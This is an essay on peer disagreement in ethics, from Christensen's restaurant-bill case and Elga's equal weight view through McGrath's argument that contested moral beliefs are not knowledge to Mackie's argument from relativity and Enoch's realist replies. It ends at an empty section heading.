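# Peer disagreement about moral questions and moral expertise

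## What makes someone a peer on a moral question

People who seem equally informed, careful and intelligent disagree about abortion, eating meat and capital punishment. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask whether learning of such a disagreement should make each side less confident. Moral philosophers ask whether it counts against moral knowledge, or even against the existence of moral facts. They also ask whether there are moral experts, people much more reliable than most at answering moral questions, who could settle these disagreements. The moral debate is older than the epistemologists' debate. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that the best explanation of so much persistent moral disagreement is that there are no moral facts. The epistemologists' debate took its present shape in the 2000s, and its standard examples are not about morality.

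### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people who finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and decide to split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and his friend becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, she has been right as often as he has. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen concludes that the first diner should become much less confident in $43 and treat the two figures as about equally likely. Hardly anyone disputes this verdict, but philosophers disagree about what explains it, and so about how far it generalises.

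Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question when each is about as likely as the other to judge it correctly, usually because their evidence and reasoning ability match. Some philosophers instead define peers by evidence and intellectual virtues alone. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, gives a reason to define peers by how likely they are to be right: a professional mathematician is better than most people at mathematics but no more likely to get 4 × 12 right. Two people can therefore be peers on some questions but not others.

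*Credence* is degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. *Conciliationism* is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement requires you to lower your confidence. In its strongest common form, the *equal weight view*, a peer's opinion counts as much as your own. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, states this as a rule to move halfway, so that someone with credence 0.8 who meets a peer with credence 0.2 moves to 0.5. This is too crude as a general formula. If your credence is 0.92 and an equally reliable friend independently reaches 0.91, her answer is evidence that you didn't make a mistake, and you should probably raise your credence.

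On the *steadfast view*, you may sometimes keep your confidence even when a peer disagrees. One version lets you give your own judgement some extra weight because it is yours. Another lets you keep your confidence if you did in fact read the evidence correctly.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues against both versions with an example. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. They never learn the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right each time they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right about seventy times and her friend about thirty, and that she was therefore the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagree. Elga calls this reasoning bootstrapping and thinks it absurd, even if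 she really did judge the races better.

### Setting one's own reasoning aside

The diner could reason that because the share is $43 and his friend got $45, she must have made a mistake this time, however good she usually is. Christensen rules this out in a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, with a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, when you assess someone's opinion on a question to decide whether to change your own, you may not rely on your own reasoning about that question. Without some such rule, a beginner could dismiss a roomful of experts simply because they disagreed with him.

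Independence still allows you to discount some people's opinions. If a mother is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school, you can discount her opinion because parents overrate their children, which you know without having any view about this child's playing. You can also dismiss absurd answers. Suppose the friend at dinner says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner may stay confident because he has checked his answer against the total, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't checked hers.

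Steadfast theorists object that the rule ignores evidence. In Thomas Kelly's example, as Christensen retells it, two peers look at evidence that supports a credence of 0.2. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, even though only one of them reasoned well. Worse, two peers who misjudge the same evidence and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 would both move to 0.8, which would seem to make 0.8 reasonable.

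Christensen answers that conciliationism only describes how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. Someone who misread the original evidence still has that mistake to correct after meeting a peer. This deals with the pair at 0.8, but the person who got it right must still give up a correct conclusion because of someone else's error. Christensen accepts this, and his case of a larger dinner makes it easier to accept. If seventeen expert calculators all got $45, an ordinary diner who held on to $43 would be irrational, even if $43 later turned out to be correct. A steadfast theorist who thinks correct reasoning outweighs the disagreement of one peer has to explain why it doesn't outweigh the disagreement of seventeen experts.

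### Nothing like a calculator

The friends at dinner know they are peers because they have checked their past disputes with a calculator and know how often each was right. Ethics has no obvious equivalent of the calculator. Weather forecasters earn trust when their predictions come true, but, as Cosker-Rowland notes, many philosophers think that no similar check shows whose purely moral judgements have been right. (Sarah McGrath draws on this lack of a check to argue that contested moral beliefs are not knowledge.) Katia Vavova adds in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) that people know roughly what it is for eyesight or mental arithmetic to work properly, but that it is controversial how anyone comes to have true moral beliefs.

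Knowing the relevant facts, reasoning carefully on other subjects and having no personal stake in the answer all help to make someone a *moral peer*, an epistemic peer on a moral question, but they aren't enough by themselves. Careful reasoning on other subjects may not carry over to morality, just as skill at mental arithmetic is no reason to trust a person's physics. And someone could share all your factual beliefs and still have appalling moral ones.

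The other substitute is the person's record on other moral questions. If you think she is right about slavery, torture, and what she owes her parents, you expect her to be fairly reliable about euthanasia. This comes closest to the diners' track record, but you check her answers against your own. Much of the agreement is also on easy questions, such as whether torturing for fun is wrong, so it shows little about how either person handles hard ones.

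### Ann and Beth

Elga applies this second substitute to Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann thinks Beth is thoughtful, well informed and honest. To decide whether Beth is also her peer about abortion, Ann has to set aside both her own reasoning about abortion and Beth's contrary opinion, and ask which of them would more likely be right if they disagreed.

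Even with that reasoning set aside, Ann has other grounds for judging Beth's reliability. The two have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. Since they bear closely on abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too, and so does not count her as a peer. Beth can reason the same way about Ann. The equal weight view then gives neither of them a reason to move towards the other's view, and if Ann thinks Beth's record is bad enough, Beth's dissent should even make Ann a little more confident in her own. A multiplication problem is different because your opinion of a friend's arithmetic doesn't depend on your answers to a set of related disputed questions.

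Elga needs this result because the equal weight view otherwise seems to require people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial question, a consequence he calls spinelessness.

Critics think Elga gets this result too easily. They say Ann has no right to assume that she is correct about souls and rights, which are just as disputed as abortion. In their view, she should treat the whole cluster as one big disagreement and set aside her views on all of it. Elga's own horse race example strengthens the complaint, because Ann rates Beth poorly by counting their disagreements and assuming that she herself was right in each one.

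Elga answers that once Ann sets aside the whole cluster, there is no longer any fact about what she thinks of Beth's moral judgement. Most of his case depends on this answer. By comparison, you can say what you think of the singer Jennifer Lopez leaving aside the tabloids, but not leaving aside the belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on it. Ann can't rely on Beth's good judgement about mathematics or films either, since Ann's opinions about which abilities go with good moral reasoning are part of her moral outlook. Beth was never a peer about the cluster, so the bootstrapping argument, which starts from two people who count each other as peers, doesn't apply.

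This would be convincing if Ann and Beth shared almost no moral beliefs, but most political opponents share many. People on both sides of the abortion debate condemn slavery and killing innocent people for fun, and Cosker-Rowland thinks that such common ground is often enough to judge someone a peer. *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) uses this point to pose a dilemma. If conciliationists define the dispute narrowly, Ann may use her views on related questions against Beth, which looks dogmatic. If they define it widely, the moral beliefs that the two still share give Ann reason to trust Beth after all. Elga grants that friends who differ only on abortion and a few linked issues may have to give each other's views significant weight. He seems to underestimate how many real opponents are more like those friends than like Ann and Beth.

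### From peers to agnosticism

How much moral belief would survive if peers were common? Vavova sets out the sceptic's argument in three lines:

1. When peers disagree about something, they should become agnostic about it.
2. Peers disagree about a great many moral questions.
3. So people should be agnostic about a great many moral questions.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Others, including Kieran Setiya, find it absurd and reject the first premise. Vavova accepts the first premise but argues against the second.

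She says that some apparent moral disagreements are really factual. For example, two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters murder. But her main argument is that many moral opponents have no good reason to regard each other as peers. She imagines a range of people who disagree with you about abortion. A friend at one end agrees with you about every other moral question. Someone further along, from the opposite political camp, disagrees with you about much more. Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath at the far end, disagrees with you about every moral question.

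The friend's dissent ought to trouble you most. You can set abortion aside and still have plenty of shared ground on which to judge her about as reliable as yourself, so you should revise. With Clarisse, Independence takes away everything you might have used. You may not argue that she is unreliable because she approves of murder, but neither have you anything left with which to show that she is your equal. (Vavova places the political opponent in between, and sides with Hilary Kornblith against Elga in thinking that people like his Ann and Beth do have enough in common to be worried by each other.)

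Nathan King doubts that lacking evidence about the other person is enough to justify keeping your belief. He argues that if you can't say whether you or Clarisse is more reliable, you already have reason to doubt your belief, and you need positive grounds for thinking yourself better placed. Vavova replies that this demands too much. Her example is Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything, even whether snow is white. You have no neutral grounds for trusting yourself over Zelda, so King's standard would require you to give up every belief you hold. This is the ancient problem of answering a total sceptic, and moral disagreement adds nothing to it. Vavova proposes a weaker rule, that you should revise your belief when you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely to be right.

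The weaker rule seems the better account of what disagreement shows, but it doesn't settle what you may believe about Clarisse, because you have no independent reason to think her either your equal or your inferior. Vavova admits this and says that a general theory of rationality has to settle it. So Vavova's reply shows that conciliationism doesn't undermine your belief that murder is wrong, but the justification of that belief has to come from something else, perhaps a defence of self-trust like David Enoch's.

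Vavova concedes part of the sceptic's case. She holds that friends who share a moral outlook but disagree about euthanasia should be agnostic about it, and that philosophers of the standing of Christine Korsgaard and Peter Singer should be agnostic about which moral theory is true. She doesn't find this absurd, because the evidence on such questions is unclear and people's identities are tied to the answers, so a modest person would have been near agnosticism before meeting anyone who disagreed.

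Vavova also expects such cases to be few. If two like-minded friends still disagree after settling the facts, she argues, they probably disagree about some basic principle, and then they have less in common than they thought. But a disagreement about a basic principle need not extend to many other questions. Two people can disagree fundamentally about whether animals' interests count as much as human ones and agree about practically everything else. Cosker-Rowland uses disagreements of this kind to object to Vavova's argument, and the objection succeeds because only disagreement across many questions removes the grounds for counting someone as a peer.

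The number of peers on each side also matters. If a hundred peers split evenly, agnosticism seems right, but if seventy of them agree with you, Vavova thinks you can stay fairly confident. Cosker-Rowland cites surveys in which Americans split almost evenly on abortion, the death penalty and physician-assisted suicide. These surveys don't identify which respondents are peers, but it would be surprising if all the peers were on one side.

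Martin Sticker gives a different reason to think moral peers are scarce in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion* (2017). Two diners who disagree about a bill both know that the evidence is the printed total. In a moral dispute, you often don't know what the other person counts as evidence or how heavily she weighs it, because that depends on her whole outlook. You may therefore be unable to judge her a peer. Or you may know that she relies on, say, scripture, but give it no weight, while she gives no weight to what you rely on. In that case, neither of you will count the other as a peer.

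Ignorance of this kind is a good reason not to change one's view much on hearing a stranger's opinion or a poll result, though conversation can remove it. Mutual disregard is harder to remove, but dismissing someone's view because of it comes close to what Independence rules out, since the dispute may be about what counts as evidence. Neither obstacle gives two old friends much reason to dismiss each other's views if they have argued about eating meat for years, know exactly which considerations move each other, and still disagree.

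## McGrath's argument that contested moral beliefs are not knowledge

Sarah McGrath argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that neither of two such friends knows whether eating meat is wrong, even if one of them is right. Her argument runs:

1. Our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions are CONTROVERSIAL.
2. CONTROVERSIAL beliefs are not knowledge.
3. So our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions are not knowledge.

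McGrath uses CONTROVERSIAL, in capitals, as a technical term. Your belief is CONTROVERSIAL if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are wrong than that you are. The contested moral questions include when, if ever, the death penalty, abortion and eating meat are permissible, and how much people must give to those in dire need.

McGrath takes the condition from *The Methods of Ethics* by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who asked when anyone can be certain of a moral principle that seems self-evident. In the passage she uses, Sidgwick considers a case in which his judgement conflicts with someone else's and he has "no more reason to suspect error in the other mind" than in his own. Sherman (2014) also quotes this passage in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*.

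McGrath supports the second premise with a case about a train. You think it leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that Alice looked at an old timetable, or that she is often careless about train times, you can still know when the train leaves. If you have no such reason to think she is mistaken, you seem not to know, even if you are right. But you remember seeing a quarter past on the timetable, which is a reason of a sort to think Alice is wrong. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, therefore adds that your reason for thinking her wrong must be independent of the disagreement, much as Christensen's Independence requires.

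Sherman finds the first premise of McGrath's argument more troubling than its conclusion. The conclusion may sound mild, because you could be fairly confident about when the train leaves without knowing it. But if people you have no reason to trust less than yourself think you are wrong about abortion, you may not be justified in your belief at all, whether or not it would otherwise count as knowledge.

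The argument has no bearing on whether there are moral truths, since a moral belief could be true without anyone knowing it. It also doesn't threaten beliefs that nearly everyone shares. A few clever people have denied that there is an external world, but McGrath says that the distribution of opinion is a reason to suspect them of error. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Moral Disagreement" (2021) makes the same point about the belief that pain is bad, although Mackie and a few others reject every positive moral claim. McGrath also doesn't say that knowledge about abortion is permanently out of reach, since opinion could shift or someone could find a good reason to discount one side. In her 2019 book *Moral Knowledge*, she adopts the working hypothesis that people can gain moral knowledge in all the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, according to a review by Phillips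 (2020).

### Why nobody can point to a moral expert

Many people reject evolution, but this doesn't stop others from knowing that it happened. According to McGrath, if you know that the relevant experts agree with you, you have a reason to suspect your opponents of error, and your belief isn't CONTROVERSIAL. Her first premise therefore requires that nobody can appeal to experts in this way about abortion. She allows that some people may be much better than most at answering moral questions, but she denies that anyone, including the experts themselves, can tell who they are.

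McGrath's main reason is that moral philosophers and priests, unlike weather forecasters, have no independent check on their accuracy. She counts a check as independent only if there is no significant controversy about whether it is a check. She adds that long and careful work by moral philosophers hasn't brought their opinions together. She also doesn't accept a degree in ethics as a credential, because she thinks it equally plausible that the best moral training is to grow up among virtuous people who spend little time examining arguments.

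Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that this test for experts is too strict, because it would also take away our knowledge of the Earth's age. Young-earth creationists believe the Earth is at most 10,000 years old and regard their pastors as the experts. The obvious check is the fossil record, but some pastors say God planted it to make the Earth look old. Cosker-Rowland answers on McGrath's behalf that, other things being equal, a theory that needs fewer kinds of thing is better, and planted fossils need a supernatural planter. There is no further check on this principle of parsimony, but almost everyone who has thought about it accepts it, including Thomas Aquinas and, as far as Cosker-Rowland can tell, the creationists.

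This preserves the claim that we know the age of the Earth, but it somewhat weakens McGrath's argument. If a standard that both sides accept is enough to show that one side is more likely to be wrong, then people in a moral dispute need to agree only on some signs of bad judgement, not on a list of moral facts.

Decker and Groll's other example is the columnist Marilyn vos Savant. In 1990 a reader asked her about a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with a goat behind it. Vos Savant said, correctly, that the contestant should switch to the remaining door. People with doctorates in mathematics wrote to tell her she was wrong, and the controversy died down only after about 1,000 school experiments had confirmed her answer. McGrath's argument seems to imply that vos Savant didn't know the answer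 until then. Cosker-Rowland thinks she did, because her critics never engaged with her argument and she could explain their mistake by pointing out that the right answer is very counterintuitive. Someone working on a new moral question, such as drone strikes, might be in the same position until the replies came in. But Cosker-Rowland leaves open whether the exception applies in ethics, where two people might reason equally well and still reach different conclusions.

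The case also shows that a lack of convergence proves little. In 1990 the people who understood the puzzle disagreed, and some of them were right. Moral philosophers could likewise disagree because some of them are reliable and others aren't, although outsiders would then struggle to tell who is reliable. Cross (2015), in *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement*, defends a version of the view that disagreement keeps moral philosophers from counting as experts, but notes that both sides of the debate about their expertise have rejected it.

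Even if nobody can identify a moral expert, it doesn't follow that everyone is a peer. Sherman points out that you may still have reason to think your opponent is more likely to be mistaken than you are. For example, you can know that Alice was reading last year's timetable without being an expert on railways.

McGrath has a more direct reason for thinking opponents are peers. She argues that even Elga's Ann and Beth share so many moral beliefs that Ann should expect Beth to do about as well as she does on the hard questions. Killoren (2010), in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, accepts this but, like Vavova, thinks the number of peers on each side matters, and Beth is only one person.

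### The abolitionists

King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that the key premise of McGrath's argument is poorly supported and probably false. He points to the abolitionists. They knew that many defenders of the slave trade had money in it, and they had good reason to think that this skewed their opponents' moral judgement. So they could hold a hotly contested moral belief that wasn't CONTROVERSIAL.

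In her *Reply to King* (2011), McGrath agrees about the abolitionists, but she asks whether anyone can name a present controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. King thought the present would probably resemble the past, but as Sherman reports, he didn't name a present example.

McGrath gave up part of her case by agreeing that financial interest makes people worse at ethics. No independent check shows this. People infer it from how such interests affect judgement elsewhere, and she now accepts that inference. Eating meat then looks like an obvious example that meets her challenge, since nearly everyone who defends it also enjoys it.

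In the reply, though, McGrath says that discounting many of your opponents isn't enough, because a single dissenter whom you can't fault makes your belief CONTROVERSIAL. If you believe that eating meat is wrong, one lifelong vegetarian who sees nothing wrong with it would be enough. Sherman finds this hard to square with McGrath's 2008 chapter, in which the distribution of opinion was a reason to suspect a lone dissenter. The 2008 position is better, because on the 2011 version one stubborn guest could deprive seventeen expert calculators of their knowledge of what each person owes.

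### Sherman's two present cases

Sherman answers McGrath's challenge with two of his own beliefs: that the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and that societies should treat women more or less as men's equals. Many people around the world reject each of them.

Sherman begins with what would follow from treating everyone as a moral peer. In a 2014 Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans said that human cloning was wrong. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with it, but if each respondent's judgement were as good as his, he would have to become highly confident of the opposite. Worse, if propaganda spreads moral views faster than careful argument does, treating everyone as a peer would make propaganda the better guide to what is right.

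So Sherman looks for an advantage over his opponents. He has studied ethics, he knows plenty of gay people and many women who do well in traditionally male roles, and he has heard moving sermons about equality in a Unitarian church. Most people who share any one of these experiences agree with him. But his opponents can say that the sermons indoctrinated him and that his acquaintances put him under peer pressure. He therefore proposes that you may claim an advantage only under three conditions:

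1. Most people who have an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
2. Even the people who lack it would probably have to admit that it is one if they thought about it.
3. You can plausibly explain why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

Open-mindedness seems to qualify. People who refuse to consider that they might be wrong will keep their mistakes, and everyone easily sees this in an opponent. Sherman suspects that many opponents of same-sex marriage are dogmatic in this sense because they think it wrong to doubt their faith. He also mentions the habit of clinging to old views. Most moral traditions honour prophets or reformers whom people at first resisted, so their followers have to admit that people often give up mistaken moral views too slowly. His last example is training in spotting errors such as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports one's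 own opinion.

Sherman has to show that most people who are open-minded and well trained are on his side. He doubts that most people on his side are open-minded and well trained, but his argument doesn't require it. It also allows for a few opponents he can't fault, such as the philosopher John Finnis.

He admits that he has no hard evidence for any of it, and that his failure to notice defects of his own is only weak evidence that he has none. He therefore treats his explanation of the disagreement as a hypothesis to test. For instance, he wonders whether people oppose physician-assisted suicide because they don't like to think about their own deaths. If so, people who have to face death should be more likely to approve of assisted suicide, other things being equal. Until someone tests such a hypothesis, he says, he should probably be less confident than he would be without the disagreement.

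This is a good answer to the claim that everyone is a moral peer, but a weaker defence of moral knowledge. A belief that depends on an untested guess about other people's biases may be justified, but it is hardly knowledge. The answer also works best when most of the dogmatists are on one side, and on abortion the open-minded people might be divided too.

### Do past majorities count?

If everyone alive is a peer, it is hard to see why the dead shouldn't be. Killoren considers slavery in the American South before the Civil War. If most people who have ever lived would have found it permissible, and they were as good at moral judgement as people are now, then on the equal weight view anyone who relies on moral intuitions should think that it was probably permissible. McGrath doesn't think it was, but she writes in her 2019 book, as quoted by Phillips, that the claim that it was unjust "would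 have seemed obviously false to countless human beings who thoroughly understood it".

Killoren finds the natural response, that those people were less reliable, surprisingly hard to support. A slaveholder would have been outraged to see his own mother enslaved and probably couldn't have said what made other women different, but these attitudes don't contradict each other. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person rather than five, yet wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the five, and they can't say what the difference is either. Slaveholders knew that slaves married and spoke English, and they had seen cruelties that people today can only imagine. If they also disagreed with us about many other moral questions, that would show that at least one group was unreliable, but not which.

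Sherman thinks Killoren gives too little weight to the racist misinformation that helped sustain slavery. McGrath seems to agree, since people can now recognise as false many racist claims that were once open questions. It is also doubtful that there ever was a majority who accepted slavery. Slavery in the Americas was unusually brutal, so someone who accepted ancient slavery might have rejected it. In some places most of the inhabitants were slaves, whose opinions were rarely written down. And as Killoren himself says, the world's population grew rapidly during the period when opposition to slavery became widespread.

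Killoren attacks the equal weight view because he doesn't want to rely on a head count. Someone might search a crowd of ten thousand of your moral peers for ten who approve of slavery and bring them to you. Killoren calls such an encounter rigged. It shouldn't worry you, because the searcher could have found ten even if 99.9% of the crowd agreed with you.

Killoren then imagines a tribe in which a disease has killed everyone who thought slavery wrong. Lisa, a visitor who thinks it wrong, finds that everyone in the tribe disagrees with her. But she would have found this even if only 1% of the tribe had approved of slavery before the disease, so their unanimity is weak evidence that she is mistaken. A similar disease in her own tribe killed everyone who approved of slavery. Killoren argues that this gives her no reason to trust her own intuition less, since she didn't learn what her intuition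 was by meeting survivors. He suggests that biological and cultural evolution may have filtered real people's intuitions in a similar way, and that we may therefore discount the intuitions of people with a different history.

By the same reasoning, a member of the other tribe may go on believing that slavery is permissible after meeting Lisa. Killoren accepts this, but it is a serious drawback in a defence of the belief that slavery is wrong. The defence also does not cover disagreement with people who share one's own history. Killoren concedes that he might have to give the views of a Ku Klux Klan member from his own culture as much weight as his own, and is reassured only because there are so few Klan members. On abortion and eating meat, each side includes many people from the same culture, so Killoren's argument does not defend the beliefs that McGrath discusses.

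### How far ethicists agree

Surveys can test McGrath's claim that moral philosophers don't converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Mark Boespflug that found clear majorities on several of the questions she mentions. Boespflug advertised the first of his two surveys on popular philosophy websites and counted the answers of 364 people with a doctorate or master's degree in philosophy, 92% of whom named some area of ethics as a specialisation or competence. For the second, he invited 136 ethicists from a random sample of 28 American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

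In the first survey, 91% of those who took a side thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester, 82.5% in the second and 51% in the third. Of those who work on punishment, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. Of those who work on assisted dying, 78% thought physician-assisted death was morally permissible. In the second survey, which showed broadly the same pattern, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone thought chattel slavery was immoral. Opinion was much more evenly split on which general moral theory is correct and on whether zoos are acceptable.

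These figures leave out the people who were unsure. Boespflug treats them as neutral, but an ethicist who has studied abortion for years and still suspends judgement disagrees with someone who is certain. Even so, the majorities are larger than one would expect from McGrath's description of the field. Vavova's point about numbers implies that a conciliationist who regards ethicists as peers could stay fairly confident if 85% of them agreed with her.

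That depends on the 85% having reached their views more or less independently. Respondents were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative. Liberals may be more likely to go into ethics, or graduate students may learn which opinions are respectable. In either case, a fiftieth ethicist's opposition to the death penalty adds little to the evidence from the first few.

Boespflug doubts that ethicists simply think alike, since they disagree so much about moral theory. He also argues that politics doesn't neatly predict their answers. In the first survey, for example, 55% of conservatives wanted stricter gun laws. But politics seems to matter a great deal on some of the standard contested questions. Only 10% of conservatives in that survey were pro-choice, and only 21% thought physician-assisted death permissible. The second survey provides little evidence about conservatives, because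 nearly all its percentages for them are multiples of 25, which suggests that it included about four.

The disagreement about theory is hard to interpret. Ethicists' agreement about capital punishment is impressive if they started from rival theories and reached the same view separately, but not if they opposed capital punishment first and then each found a theory to support it. It would help to know what they thought before they studied ethics, and whether ethicists in countries with very different politics agree with them. About 60% of the first survey's respondents lived in the United States, and everyone in the second worked there.

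Sherman notes that more than 200 years ago Mary Wollstonecraft and Jeremy Bentham set out basic arguments for treating women equally and accepting homosexuality, and that most philosophers and much of society have gradually come to accept those arguments. This is better evidence of reliability than a present-day majority, because the arguments came long before the conclusions were popular. A fair test, though, would also have to count the causes that philosophers took up early but that later generations abandoned.

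## Mackie's argument against moral facts and Enoch's replies

If McGrath is right, nobody knows whether eating meat is wrong, but it may still be wrong. J. L. Mackie drew the more radical conclusion from moral disagreement that there are no moral facts. He was arguing against *moral realism*, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or feels. If Mackie is right, nobody has moral knowledge, because there are no moral facts to know.

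Disagreement alone doesn't show that there are no moral facts. Many ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and people now think it wrong, but the Greeks may have been mistaken. Mackie knew this and based his argument on what best explains the disagreement.

### Ways of life

Mackie set out his "argument from relativity" in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He starts from the way moral codes vary between societies and periods, and between classes within one society. Mackie thinks this variation is better explained by moral codes reflecting how people live than by people everywhere perceiving the same objective values, most of them very badly. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. Scientists disagree too, but Mackie thinks this is because they speculate from inadequate evidence, so their disagreements don't count against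 scientific facts.

Philosophers usually read this as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Moral codes vary widely.
2. The best explanation is that they reflect ways of life, and not objective moral facts.
3. So there are no objective moral facts.

Folke Tersman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement, objects that the explanation does not settle whether moral facts exist. Monogamy might be right even if people approve of it only because they practise it. Similarly, a child's belief that the Earth goes round the Sun is true even if the child holds it only because everyone at school does.

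Tersman thinks Mackie's explanation supports a weaker claim, that we don't need moral facts to explain moral disagreement. This claim could still count against realism if ways of life also explain moral agreement. Some realists argue that people now largely agree about slavery because they have gradually discovered the truth about it. If a change in how people live explains this agreement just as well, the agreement is no longer evidence for realism. But on this reading, disagreement plays only a small part in the case against moral facts.

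A more direct argument needs an extra assumption, such as David Wiggins's idea that people will come to agree on a truth in favourable circumstances. Realism then seems to predict more agreement than there is. Hardly any realist wants to reply that moral facts exist but we cannot discover them. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, calls that view logically coherent but with "about zero appeal". So realists have to explain why so many people have missed facts they could have discovered.

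### Self-interest and other sources of error

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) offers such an explanation. He first questions whether all moral disagreement needs explaining, since agreement may be more surprising given how badly people reason. Like Vavova, he grants that some moral disagreements are really about nonmoral facts, but he doesn't think this explains every case. A Nazi who learned that Jews and "Aryans" feel pain in the same way would not start supporting human rights as a result.

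Enoch attributes the remaining disagreement to ordinary sources of error. Moral questions are complicated, and people reason carelessly, fail to imagine themselves in someone else's position, and fall for manipulation. Above all, they believe what suits them. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give almost all their money to famine relief, and that failing to do so is nearly as bad as murder. Even if they are right, it is unsurprising that almost everyone disagrees, because anyone who agreed would have to give up nearly everything or admit to being a terrible person.

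Self-interest would also explain why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where they usually have little at stake. They disagree much more about scientific questions that bear on their interests or religious convictions, as evolution does for creationists. Enoch adds that people's moral opinions tend to match their interests. It was the American South that defended slavery, and it would be surprising if the rich believed in socialism and the poor in libertarianism.

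This explanation works well for slavery and famine relief, but less well for several of the questions McGrath discusses. Few people on either side of the death penalty debate expect to be executed or murdered, and two friends who both enjoy meat can disagree about whether to eat it. Enoch can appeal to other sources of error, though he admits he has only sketched these explanations. He points out that Mackie's argument is incomplete until someone shows that these explanations are worse than Mackie's own explanation.

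Some realists add that the hardest moral questions have no determinate answer. Enoch is suspicious of this claim. If there is no fact about whether abortion is permissible, then campaigners on both sides are wrong to think there is, and the realist must explain two mistakes instead of one.

Evidence about actual moral differences doesn't settle the matter. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute this to a culture of honour, which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many settlers in the South came from herding regions, where a man with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to have his cattle stolen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argue that Northerners and Southerners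 might still disagree about such violence if they knew all the facts and reasoned well. One reply is that few people on either side have examined their moral beliefs systematically, and that they might agree if they did.

The case fits Mackie's account, since the herding came first and the approval of violence followed. But it also fits Enoch's, since the herders benefited from the violence.

Enoch thinks people's existing beliefs about moral facts partly determine which explanation of disagreement seems best to them. Someone with good independent reasons for realism will naturally prefer to explain disagreement by bias and error. Mackie's argument can therefore add to a wider case against realism, but has limited force by itself. Mackie also can't object that realists accuse too many people of error, because his own view implies that everyone who believes in objective values is mistaken.

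### Joan and John

Another argument against realism requires only that a certain kind of disagreement be possible. According to this argument, if two people could disagree about a moral question without either being at fault, then there is no fact that either has missed.

Whether faultless disagreement counts against moral facts depends on what counts as a fault. If only contradicting yourself counts, faultless disagreement is easy to imagine, but it proves little, since physics has plenty of crazy but consistent theories and physical facts still exist. If any false belief counts, realists will say that at least one side in a moral dispute is always at fault. Enoch therefore looks for something in between, which he calls a cognitive shortcoming. His main examples are bad logic and missing evidence.

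The usual reason for believing that moral disagreements without any such shortcoming are possible is that we seem to meet them. Intelligent, careful and well-informed people discuss a moral question at length and still disagree. Enoch answers with an example from arithmetic. Joan and John separately work through the same complicated calculation and get different results. You think highly of both, and you can see that they are sober, alert and careful. You still conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, even if you can't say where, because you already believe that the calculation has only one right answer.

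Suppose that Dan and Dana disagree about whether the state should criminalise certain drugs, and you can find no fault in either. If you already believe in moral facts, you can again conclude that at least one of them is wrong. An opponent who insists that both are faultless is assuming that there is no fact for them to get wrong, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

This is a good defence of moral facts, but it doesn't show that anyone knows them. You learn that Joan or John made a mistake, but you don't learn which one did. If you were Joan, you would be in the same position as Christensen's diner and should become much less confident in your result. Someone could therefore accept everything Enoch says about Joan and John and still agree with McGrath about abortion.

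The defence also works only for people who already have a reason to be realists. Enoch offers one in other work, where he argues that nobody can sincerely deliberate about what to do without believing that there are truths about what one should do. But he concedes that apparently faultless disagreement has some weight against realism for someone who is undecided and finds it implausible that either side is at fault. This is a significant concession, since an argument about moral facts is most useful to people who haven't made up their minds. Enoch also concedes that widespread agreement might have been evidence for realism, and that realists are therefore slightly worse off without it.

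Enoch thinks the most serious problem for his kind of realism is explaining how people's moral beliefs could match objective moral truths at all. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed, but disagreement rules out some ways of solving it. For example, if a realist says that moral truths are self-evident to anyone who understands them, it is hard to explain how so many ancient Greeks failed to see that slavery was wrong.

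### Do arguments from disagreement defeat themselves?

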